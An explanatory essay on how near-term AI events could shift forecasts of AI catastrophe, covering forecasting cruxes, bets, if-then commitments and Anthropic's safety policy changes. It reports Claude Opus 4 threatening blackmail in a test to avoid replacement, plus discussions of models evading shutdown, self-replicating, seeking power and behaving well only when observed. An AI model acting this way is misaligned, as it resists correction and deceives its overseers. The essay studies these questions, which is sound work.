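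## How far a result by 2030 can move a belief about 2100

Many forecasts of AI catastrophe run to 2100, so hardly anyone making them will see the outcome. But forecasters can work out now how an earlier event would change their forecasts. If an AI risk advocate and someone who doubts the danger both do this for the same event, they can calculate whether learning the result should bring their forecasts closer together.

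### One forecast as an average of two

Call the catastrophe *U*, and let *C* be an event that either happens by 2030 or doesn't. A consistent forecaster's probability for *U* is a weighted average of two conditional forecasts:

P(*U*) = P(*C*) × P(*U* if *C* happens) + (1 − P(*C*)) × P(*U* if *C* doesn't happen).

Forecasters can use this to check their own numbers. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, imagines an expert who gives *U* about 10% without much thought. The expert then considers a related event, estimates the three numbers on the right-hand side, and finds that they imply 13% for *U*. The expert then has to revise at least one of these estimates, often the hasty 10%.

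*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a 2023 experiment, illustrates the formula with two forecasters. One is concerned about AI and gives catastrophe a 25% chance. An event that is 20% likely would lower her forecast to 6.2%. If it doesn't happen, her forecast rises to 29.7%, and 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. The other forecaster is sceptical and starts at 1%. A different event, also 20% likely, would raise his forecast to 3.37%. If it doesn't happen, his forecast falls to 0.41%.

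The value of information measures how far a person expects their forecast to move when they learn the answer to a question. The concerned forecaster has a 20% chance of moving by 18.8 percentage points and an 80% chance of moving by 4.7, for an average of about 7.5. The sceptic's average is slightly under 1.

The institute prefers a logarithmic scale, because it thinks a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. If *p* is the present forecast and *x* the forecast after the answer, the size of the move is

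*D*(*x*, *p*) = *x* log(*x*/*p*) + (1 − *x*) log((1 − *x*)/(1 − *p*)).

The value of information is the average of *D* over the two possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. The institute divides this by the value of knowing *U* for certain. The concerned forecaster's question scores about 5% and the sceptic's nearly 10%. These are roughly the scores that the typical participant in each group gave their own best question, so even a well-chosen event would leave at least 90% of their uncertainty in place.

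### Why the gap may not close

Now suppose, unlike the institute, that the two forecasters are watching the same event.

| Outcome | Chance, according to both | Concerned | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It happens | 20% | 6.2% | 3.37% | 2.8 points |
| It doesn't happen | 80% | 29.7% | 0.41% | 29.3 points |
| Average | | 25% | 1% | 24 points |

Averaged over both outcomes, the gap between the two is 24 points, the same as at the start. The event looks like an excellent crux because they would almost agree if it happened, but it probably won't happen, and then they will be further apart than before.

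The same thing happens with any event to which both people give the same probability. Let that probability be *q*. The concerned forecaster moves to *a*₁ if the event happens and *a*₀ if it doesn't, while the sceptic moves to *b*₁ or *b*₀. The expected gap is

*q*(*a*₁ − *b*₁) + (1 − *q*)(*a*₀ − *b*₀) = [*qa*₁ + (1 − *q*)*a*₀] − [*qb*₁ + (1 − *q*)*b*₀].

The two brackets on the right are the present forecasts, so the expected gap equals the present gap. This is because people with consistent beliefs can't expect to become more worried on average. If they did, they would have reason to be more worried already. If both people use the same odds for the event, they agree that neither forecast will change on average.

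This is the signed gap, which turns negative if the two trade places. Without the sign, the expected distance between them grows whenever one of the outcomes would make them swap sides. On the institute's logarithmic scale, expected disagreement in the example rises by about 30%.

People can expect their beliefs to converge only if they disagree about the near-term event itself. The institute's report imagines Alice, who is 99% sure that AGI is coming and puts the chance of doom at 60%, and Bob, who gives AGI a 1% chance and doom about 1%. Bob would also put doom at 60% if AGI arrived. The 59-point gap between them will therefore close if AGI arrives and stay at about 60 points if it doesn't. Alice is nearly certain that Bob will come to agree with her, while Bob is nearly certain that the gap will remain. An onlooker who gives AGI a 50% chance should expect the gap to halve on average.

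The value of discrimination measures how much the answer to a question should narrow the gap between two people. It equals their disagreement now minus their expected disagreement once the answer is known. The institute measures disagreement as the difference between their forecasts multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of their odds. It combines their two probabilities for the event by taking the geometric mean of their odds. It calls a question with a positive value a convergent crux and one with a negative value a divergent crux.

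This limits what bets about the speed of AI progress can settle. If an accelerationist and an AI risk advocate both give AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2030, they can't expect the outcome to bring their views on AI's danger closer together, whatever each would conclude from it. For that, they need an event whose probability they disagree about.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Eleven of the 22 people it recruited were sceptics who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100 in the institute's earlier tournament, and nine of those were superforecasters. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and similar specialists, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

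They argued about "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The sceptics doubted the danger, but they still expected AI to become highly capable. Their median forecast gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88%. Not all of them were relaxed about the risk, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

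The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They debated online, and every two weeks they met an opponent on a video call where each had to summarise the other's view. By the end, both groups could state the other side's best arguments well. The concerned group's median forecast had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%.

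The debate explained little of even that small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three of them cited how governments and the public were responding to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4, and only some of the other three cited anything they had learned in the project.

The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer horizon. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Part of the dispute over danger by 2100 is therefore about speed, but the groups' timelines differ by centuries, while most bets cover only a few years.

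The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 of them and about an hour on each of four. The answers to some questions that people often argue about would not have changed the view of the median member of either group at all. These included whether American growth would average 4% a year to 2030 and whether the government would require companies to test AI systems before deploying them.

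The concerned group gave a 43% chance that world output would exceed its previous peak by at least 15% in at least one year by 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Moll and MacAskill used the same 15% threshold for their bet on American output per person. Ten of the 22 participants thought such a boom would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no difference. Some thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, others that people had learned to control it. So if MacAskill wins, people like these will still disagree about the danger.

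For each group, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would become more worried if the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk reached 5%. The concerned group would become less worried if at least three of five named alignment researchers, one of them Paul Christiano, halved their estimates.

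The median sceptic, however, would ignore those researchers, so this question would probably push the groups apart. A concerned participant with the alias Riley put the chance of catastrophe at 30% and the chance of the researchers becoming that much less worried at 20%. Riley would drop to 15% if they did and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, gave the researchers only a 1% chance of changing their minds and would stay at practically zero either way. If the researchers don't change their minds, as Claire expects, Riley will end up more worried.

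One of the 33 questions appears to have been answered already. Participants forecast whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an open problem on David Hilbert's list, or a Millennium Prize problem. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, and AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. In 2023, the median concerned participant expected to put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if this happened and about 24% if it didn't. The sceptics expected to put it at 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. By these forecasts, the result should have barely changed either group's view of the danger, and if anything made the concerned group slightly less worried.

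### The best crux they found

The question that would do most to bring the groups' views together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can make workable plans for copying themselves, acquire the resources they need, and evade shutdown outside a controlled environment. A realistic simulation can count as evidence.

| Group (medians) | Chance of such a finding | Risk of catastrophe if evaluators find this | Risk of catastrophe if they don't |
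|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 25% | 22.8% |
| Sceptics | 1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Such a finding would raise the median sceptic's forecast tenfold, because many sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments and wanted a real demonstration. But they thought it very unlikely, so it adds little to the expected convergence between the two groups. Most of the expected convergence comes from the likelier case, in which evaluators find nothing and the concerned group becomes slightly less worried. No result would bring both groups to a forecast midway between their current ones.

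The institute measured the effect on all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. In the median pair, the sceptic, Blake, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and the concerned participant, Yael, put it at 22.9%. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and would barely change the catastrophe forecast if it came. Yael gave the finding a 31.5% chance and would raise the catastrophe forecast to 30.5% if it came or lower it to 19.4% if it didn't. The geometric mean of their odds gives the finding a 22% chance.

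Their expected gap can be calculated from a more general version of the earlier formula. If the concerned forecaster gives the event probability *q*ₐ and the sceptic gives it *q*ₛ, someone who gives it probability *w* should expect the gap to change by

(*w* − *q*ₐ)(*a*₁ − *a*₀) − (*w* − *q*ₛ)(*b*₁ − *b*₀).

For Blake and Yael, this is (0.222 − 0.315) × 11.1 points, minus a negligible term, or about −1. Their gap of 22.7 points should shrink to about 21.7. The report gives 21.48 because it applies the 5.35% reduction in disagreement, measured on its logarithmic scale, to the gap in points. Either way, the best crux that 22 people found in eight weeks should close about 5% of the gap.

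Blake and Yael would disagree on that forecast. Blake's odds imply that the gap should shrink by 1.8 points, while Yael's imply that it should hardly change. If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, the gap will widen to about 30 points, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake won't.

An undecided onlooker could learn much more from the result than either participant could. If she trusts the two groups equally and uses the medians in the table, her own estimate of catastrophe starts at about 12%. The concerned group thought the finding 25 times as probable as the sceptics did, so if it comes, she should become about 96% confident in the concerned group's view and raise her estimate to about 24%. If it doesn't come, her confidence should fall to 43% and her estimate to about 10%. But this calculation treats a group's success in predicting the near event as evidence for its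 view of 2100, and in the institute's tournament short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about risk.

These numbers are also fragile. They are conditional forecasts, and nobody knows how well calibrated people are at making those, because few have come due. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds the same gap across the whole field. One question was about two AI disasters, the second worse than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the probability of catastrophe at 37% if both occurred. After an hour, the figure was 17%, lower than the group's starting forecast. The participants also said that most new AI policies would barely change their forecasts, yet in the same weeks three of them lowered theirs because of a political response.

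With four years to go, the METR question may be hard to judge, mainly because of the condition about shutdown. One judge might accept a model that rents space from several cloud companies and restarts any copy that someone switches off, while a stricter judge might require a model that can break into secure computing centres and hide there, which is far harder. Under the rules, the evaluators choose the standard, and if they disagree, a panel decides what most of them believe.

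METR judged in August 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk by replicating itself beyond human control. That evidence is old for a field where models improve every few months. OpenAI's higher risk rating for models acting on their own doesn't settle the question either, because a model can receive that rating without showing that it could survive an attempt to shut it down.

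### Looking for better questions

The cruxes may have been weak because the participants didn't find the right ones. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tried a more systematic search in a separate project, *Conditional Trees* (2024). They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cut the human population below 5,000 before 2100, then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would substantially change that estimate. Interviewees could build these events into a tree by asking what would matter next if the first event had already happened.

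The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with rules for judging them. Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of extinction. The researchers then compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

| Question | Source | Share of the oracle's value |
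|---|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away many people's money, votes or freedom of movement by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Success at "superalignment", the control of superhuman AI | Platforms | 0.28% |
| Kurzweil and Kapor's bet on the Turing test | Platforms | 0.27% |

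Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about once in 40 attempts (*p* = 0.025). Among questions due between 2050 and 2070, those from the interviews were eleven times as informative, but that result was not statistically significant.

The ninefold gain comes from only eight people, who spent no more than a minute on each forecast. They were also fairly sceptical about AI risk, so people who fear it might produce a different ranking. The comparison also slightly favours the interviews, because platforms choose questions for how interesting they are rather than how well they would predict extinction. Even so, the result for Kurzweil and Kapor's bet is striking, because the bet is among the best known on AI and its outcome would reduce these forecasters'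 uncertainty about extinction by only about a quarter of one percent.

The topics help to explain this. About 48% of the platforms' AI questions were about AI accelerating and only 7% were about harm from it, compared with 36% and 20% of the questions from the interviews. Forecasting platforms, like bettors, have focused on speed. Someone who wants to learn about danger could do better just by asking about harm instead, though even the best question due by 2030 would leave more than 96% of the uncertainty unresolved.

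Interviews are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to ask language models for cruxes. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to break a question into four to eight smaller ones, keeping those on which reasonable forecasters would disagree and which would shift the final probability most. The first criterion is right because a crux on which everyone gives the same odds can't produce expected convergence. The second matters just as much, because people can disagree strongly about a question whose answer wouldn't change anyone's mind.

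Opponents may also need different questions because they think in different terms. Molly imagines Arjun and Bernice considering how governments would handle two crises. Arjun thinks in terms of "institutional competence", so once he knows how the first crisis went, he learns little from the second. Bernice sees the crises as separate problems, so she wants to know how both went. Molly suggests that each should forecast on the other's tree before they look for a common one. The 2023 collaboration came close to showing that this is needed. Apart from the questions about their own peers changing their minds, the two groups' top five cruxes had nothing in common.

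### Theories that predict calm

Some AI risk advocates doubt that any result by 2030 would reassure them much. In their view, an AI becomes truly dangerous only when it is capable enough to defeat humanity. A weaker system with bad goals might behave well because people can still correct it, or because it has worked out that rebelling would fail. Engineers can learn from their mistakes with weak systems, but they may get only one try with a system strong enough to take over. So these advocates would expect years of well-behaved AI and treat them as only weak evidence of safety.

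Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, attack this position. They argue that if a theory of doom makes the same predictions as its rivals until the day everyone dies, no observation before then can support it. They focus on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which they consider the nearest thing to a standard case for doom, and say it lacks the evidence they expected from its title. Barnett and Besiroglu lost the bet on seven milestones. All three write for Mechanize, whose critics, they say, tell them that their work will destroy the world. They therefore have a commercial interest in the answer, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

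Both arguments are partly right. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a serious warning by 2030, such as an AI that escapes and resists recapture, on a theory of danger, and a 2% chance on a more optimistic theory. A warning would favour the theory of danger by 5 to 1 and should raise an undecided onlooker's confidence in it from 50% to 83%. Because a warning would be evidence of danger, its absence must be evidence of safety, though the evidence is weak, as the advocates say. It favours the optimistic theory by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09 to 1, and should lower the onlooker's confidence in the theory of danger from 50% to 48%.

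An advocate therefore can't count every lapse by an AI as confirmation while dismissing every year without one as irrelevant. If the theory is that a dangerous AI will hide its intentions until it can win, catching an AI that schemes clumsily counts slightly against that theory, because such cases should be rarer if it is true. The same case might still support a different theory, in which bad goals appear early and become harder to remove.

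In one sense, the charge of making no predictions applies equally to both sides. If optimists and pessimists expect the same events before 2030, calm until then can't support the optimists either. An onlooker would have to judge by how plausible each theory seemed at the start, which is what the groups in the 2023 study disagreed about most. The sceptics thought many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while some of the concerned participants thought many separate things would have to go right for it to survive. Koçak and colleagues trace one part of the podcast debates to a similar difference in standards of evidence, and to disagreement about whether precautions are premature or overdue.

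### The predictions that risk advocates did make

AI risk advocates answer that they have made predictions. They warned that people would struggle to keep AI confined, that companies racing one another would neglect safety, and that systems with very different goals would tend to gather resources and avoid shutdown, because both help with almost any goal. The last idea is known as instrumental convergence. The 2023 collaboration put numbers on several such claims.

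| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics | Bayes factor for the concerned group if it happens | Bayes factor for the sceptics if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four peer-reviewed examples of instrumental convergence in AI models from different fields | 65% | 14% | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Developers try to disable an AI that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 6 | 1.4 |
| METR or a similar group finds that models can copy themselves, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25 | 1.3 |
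| AI kills over 10,000 people or does over $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% | 3% | 5.7 | 1.2 |
| A leading model proves able to deceive human experts for a sustained period | 15% | 5% | 3 | 1.1 |

The concerned group therefore made distinctive predictions that anyone can check by 2030. A few years without these events would not refute the group's view, however. The table shows that they thought four of the five events would probably not happen, so the absence of each would be only weak evidence against them. The events are also related, so multiplying all five factors would exaggerate the total.

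The exception is the item about instrumental convergence, which the concerned group thought likely and the sceptics did not. Either answer would favour one group by at least 2 to 1, which makes it the best of the five items for testing which group forecasts better. But the median member of each group said that the result would not change their forecast of catastrophe. One concerned participant thought such behaviour would not be very difficult to demonstrate, and a sceptic said that it would just make people less willing to trust AI to act on its own.

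### The same misbehaviour, read two ways

AI systems have since misbehaved in ways that resemble the old warnings. In May 2025 Anthropic published the results of a test of its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic told the model, which was playing an office assistant, that a new system would soon replace it. The model also had access to emails suggesting that the engineer in charge was having an affair, and it often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer cancelled the replacement. Two months later, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" on Musk's social network.

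An AI risk advocate can point out that nobody at Anthropic wanted the model to blackmail anyone. The company trained it to be a helpful assistant, and it tried to protect itself when someone threatened to shut it down, as instrumental convergence predicts. On this reading, the case confirms that companies can't reliably choose what goals their systems will have. A more capable model might blackmail more competently.

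Barnett and his co-authors see human-like failings in the model's blackmail instead of alien drives. The training data of a model that learns from human writing will include many stories about threatened characters who resort to blackmail. Anthropic also designed the test so that the model had few options other than blackmail or accepting its replacement. Barnett and his co-authors add that developers have made their models safer by trial and error, from the first GPT to GPT-5, which is how engineers usually make a technology safe. Risk advocates reply that they never disputed the success with weak models, and that it doesn't show the same methods will work on the first model strong enough to take over.

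The blackmail test is modest evidence for the risk advocates. Suppose such a result by 2025 was 90% likely if their view is right, and 60% likely if models copy human failings. The Bayes factor is then 1.5, enough to raise an onlooker's confidence in the risk advocates' view from 50% to 60%. The Grok case is weaker still, because under either view we would expect a chatbot to repeat the worst of the internet.

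The test also supports the sceptics' claim in 2023 that dangers would become apparent while people could still respond. Anthropic found the behaviour in a laboratory, before any real engineer received a threat. Two of the concerned participants had anticipated this reading, saying they would worry less if METR found dangerous abilities by 2030, because it would mean that evaluators were doing their job.

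How models behave after a fix would separate the two readings better than another example of misbehaviour. If companies train blackmail out of one model, and its more capable successors also refuse to blackmail, sabotage or deceive people in situations they weren't trained on, that would favour Barnett and his co-authors. If the behaviour keeps returning in subtler forms, that would favour Yudkowsky and Soares. A bet on this would also have to require that the models can't tell when someone is testing them, because a model that behaves well only under observation would pass every test, as the most pessimistic theory predicts.

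## Agreements that tie an event to a change of policy

A bet on whether misbehaviour returns after a fix would move money between two people but wouldn't require AI companies to change anything. Under a shared trigger, the loser instead changes position, either backing a policy they opposed or dropping one they wanted.

Like a bet, a trigger needs an event, someone to measure it and a deadline, but it also needs a promised action for each outcome. In the invented example below, an accelerationist opposes any licensing of AI developers, and an AI risk advocate campaigns for a ban on training more powerful models. The event is similar to the one in the question about self-copying models, which did most to bring the two groups closer together in the 2023 collaboration.

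| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Event | In a realistic test, a leading AI model copies itself to outside computers, pays for them and survives an attempt to shut it down |
| Measurer | Two evaluation groups, one chosen by each side, with a third named at the start in case they disagree |
| Deadline | 31 December 2029 |
| If it happens | The accelerationist publicly backs a law requiring a licence to train models above a stated size |
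| If it hasn't happened | The risk advocate stops campaigning for the ban for five years |
| If companies refuse the test | The risk advocate may go on campaigning |

Without the promise in the fifth row, the risk advocate would have nothing to lose, so the accelerationist would have no reason to sign. The last row prevents the accelerationist from winning the argument just because companies kept the evaluators out.

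### Who would sign

Suppose each scores the outcomes in points. The accelerationist gives the event a 5% chance. He would gain 2 points if the campaign for a ban stopped and lose 10 if he had to back licensing, so he expects 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.4 points. The risk advocate gives the event a 40% chance. She would gain 10 points from his support and lose 4 by dropping her campaign, so she expects 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 4 = 1.6 points. Both sign because, like people who bet, each thinks the other has the odds wrong.

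A trigger can also work between people who agree on the odds, which an ordinary bet can't. With those scores, neither would sign if both gave the event a 20% chance, because he would expect to lose 0.4 points and she would expect to lose 1.2. But his 10-point loss from backing licences assumes that he would still think them useless after a model had escaped. If the escape would convince him that licences were worth having, he would lose nothing by backing them, and he would expect to gain 1.6 points from the agreement. If years without an escape would reassure her enough that she would lose only 1 point by dropping the ban, she would expect to gain 1.2.

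People who would want the same policy either way have much less reason to sign. A risk advocate who expects a dangerous AI to behave well until it can win would want the ban just as much in 2030. If she would lose 10 points by giving it up, her expected loss is 2 points even at a 40% chance. An accelerationist who thinks licences would hand the industry to a few large companies, whatever the models can do, might put the loss at 50 points and refuse at a 5% chance. Either might still sign as a gamble if the odds seemed good enough, but they would also be the most likely to break the promise, because losing wouldn't have changed what they wanted.

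### If-then commitments

In the version that AI companies adopted, only one side makes a commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who made the feast-or-famine bet with Caplan, described it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company or regulator names a dangerous capability and the safeguards required for any model that has it, and promises to delay the model's development or release if those safeguards aren't ready.

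Karnofsky's main example is a model that can talk someone through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines a user with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The model has the capability if it gives such a person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. The company must then make sure that even a determined user can't get the advice and that terrorists are very unlikely to steal the model. If it can't do both, it shouldn't release the model or even store it.

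He thought this could appeal both to people who expect the capability soon and to those who expect it much later or never. The first group would get real safeguards quickly, and the second would expect it to require little more than some testing. This compromise addresses their disagreement about how soon the capability will arrive. Both groups still have to agree that a model with the capability would need restraining, and someone who thinks the hard part of making a bioweapon is getting the materials may not. The Carnegie Endowment acknowledges in its appendix on the risk that tight controls on supplies could make such weapons infeasible even with expert advice.

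An if-then commitment also has no deadline, so risk advocates don't have to concede anything if the capability never arrives. Accelerationists benefit only in that models without the capability are exempt from the burdensome safeguards.

Measurement is difficult too. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would be to give novices the model and count how many produce a weapon. Companies therefore begin with easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these tests is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous.

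### What Anthropic did as its models got close

Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. OpenAI's version includes the risk ratings that rose in 2025. Anthropic's record is the easiest to follow because the company publishes a log of its changes. Its first policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the underlying promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

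In May 2025 Anthropic did roughly what it had promised. It couldn't be sure that its models had crossed the policy's threshold on weapons, but it switched on the third level of safeguards anyway, including filters that screen both users' questions and the model's answers. In a review of the policy the following February, Anthropic (2026) said the safeguards had proved feasible at reasonable cost and that the policy had led it to develop them.

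According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company narrowed the security standard for that level on 14 May 2025, so that it no longer had to protect models against sophisticated insiders. It explained that the danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, not from the few employees who might be able to steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but the change made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic had to meet it.

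Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Anthropic says this mostly failed because the thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Meanwhile, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules.

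*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the same difficulty across the field. It notes a lack of stable scientific consensus and attributes it to the pace of technological change. A trigger written under these conditions will often refer to something that nobody yet knows how to measure.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause. The new version separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive explained the change by saying that unilateral promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the company didn't weaken any safeguard already in place.

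Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some now consider all such commitments worthless. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider's personal defence, replies that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Karnofsky had suggested such an escape clause in 2024. The defence is a fair reading of the old text, but in a competitive industry, a promise that lapses when rivals don't share it won't restrain a company for long.

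The remaining part of the pause depends on competitors. Anthropic describes three situations. In these, a "highly capable" model is one that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
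| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which at least one company has weak safeguards, the case that worries risk advocates most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too.

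### A threshold at twice the speed

Anthropic has changed its threshold for automating AI research more often than any other. It added the threshold in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, and revised it in the February 2026 rewrite and again that April and July. Also in October 2024, it demoted an older threshold, for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own (the ability in the invented agreement above), to a "checkpoint" that led to more testing. It had decided that this ability, at the level it first considered, didn't call for stronger safeguards.

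A model can now cross the threshold in two ways. The first is to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for AI progress to double in speed, so that one year brings what used to take two. If a normal year multiplied the effective computing power behind a model by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. For this second way, it must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

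Suppose AI makes research far faster than it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress decline. In the July revision, Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the overall pace might stay the same instead of accelerating. The reasoning is sensible, but it also removes one way the company might have had to declare the threshold crossed. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

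Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the new definition. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said there that it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold. METR examined that claim during its 11 weeks inside Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz and said it looked as if they had crossed it.

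Three days before METR published, Anthropic had told prospective investors something similar. In an updated prospectus for its share sale, reported in Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), the company said it might imminently meet its own definition, based on internal estimates and the models it expected to build. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* adds that the company had not identified any current model as meeting the threshold. The definition covers progress Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed, so there is little difference between being about to meet it and having already met it.

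METR published an estimate that benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold of 2 falls inside that interval, so whether it has been met depends on how the agreement treats uncertainty. Assuming the same proportional margin of error, a measured speed-up of about 1.4 would be enough if Anthropic had to act as soon as it could not rule out a doubling. If it had to act only when a doubling was almost certain, the measured speed-up would have to reach about 2.5. Anyone writing a trigger needs to choose between these rules in advance, because each side will prefer a different one afterwards.

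### Conditional pauses and treaties

Governments could make the same kind of promise to one another. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* (2024) calls for a treaty under which countries would stop before AI came too close to escaping human control. The AI safety institutes of Britain, America, China and other countries would decide when that point had been reached. One reader complained that this left the crucial details for later. A reader of another copy, *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, asked whether the plan was to "race to the brink" and hope that everyone could stop. The reader also asked how countries would check on each other, since the proposal relied on their having an interest in doing so.

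A group of prominent researchers suggested a broader blueprint that matches conditions to possible policies. As Transformer describes it, the conditions would include demonstrated harms as well as model capabilities. Including harms matters for the dispute about danger because they are much harder for an accelerationist to welcome than new capabilities.

By 2026, most talk of slowing AI development was conditional on what rivals would do. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked AI companies to slow down without stopping. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic CEO wants AI companies to slow model development* (2026) reports that he wanted common safety standards and permanent outside reviewers inside each company. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while President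 Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concluded from the company's prospectus that Anthropic would accept the reviewers on its own but do the rest only if the whole industry did.

### What people say would change their minds

Some opponents have jointly written down what they agree on. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity did. In July 2025, members of their team and the *AI 2027* team spent a two-day workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. That November, they published 11 points of agreement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

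The two teams define "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper, and that learns and works on its own at least as well as the best of them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if someone develops and deploys it within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. They have therefore set an event and a deadline, but they named no judge and tied no change of policy to the outcome. The *AI 2027* team thought strong AGI more likely than not within the decade, but did not say what they would give up if it didn't come.

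The two teams hardly needed to tie policy to an event, since they could campaign for the laws they both wanted whatever happened. Both already wanted independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and no AI in control of critical systems. They also agreed that it would be dangerous for a company to improve its AI rapidly in secret.

Their agreement about the near future has not lasted. In 2025 everyone involved thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later the *AI 2027* forecasters expected AI to outdo the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development, so the same workshop would now have a near-term disagreement to discuss. Both teams had also predicted that AI would not be discovering new science independently by early 2029, which the mathematical results of 2026 have already made doubtful. If that prediction failed, it would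 not favour either team.

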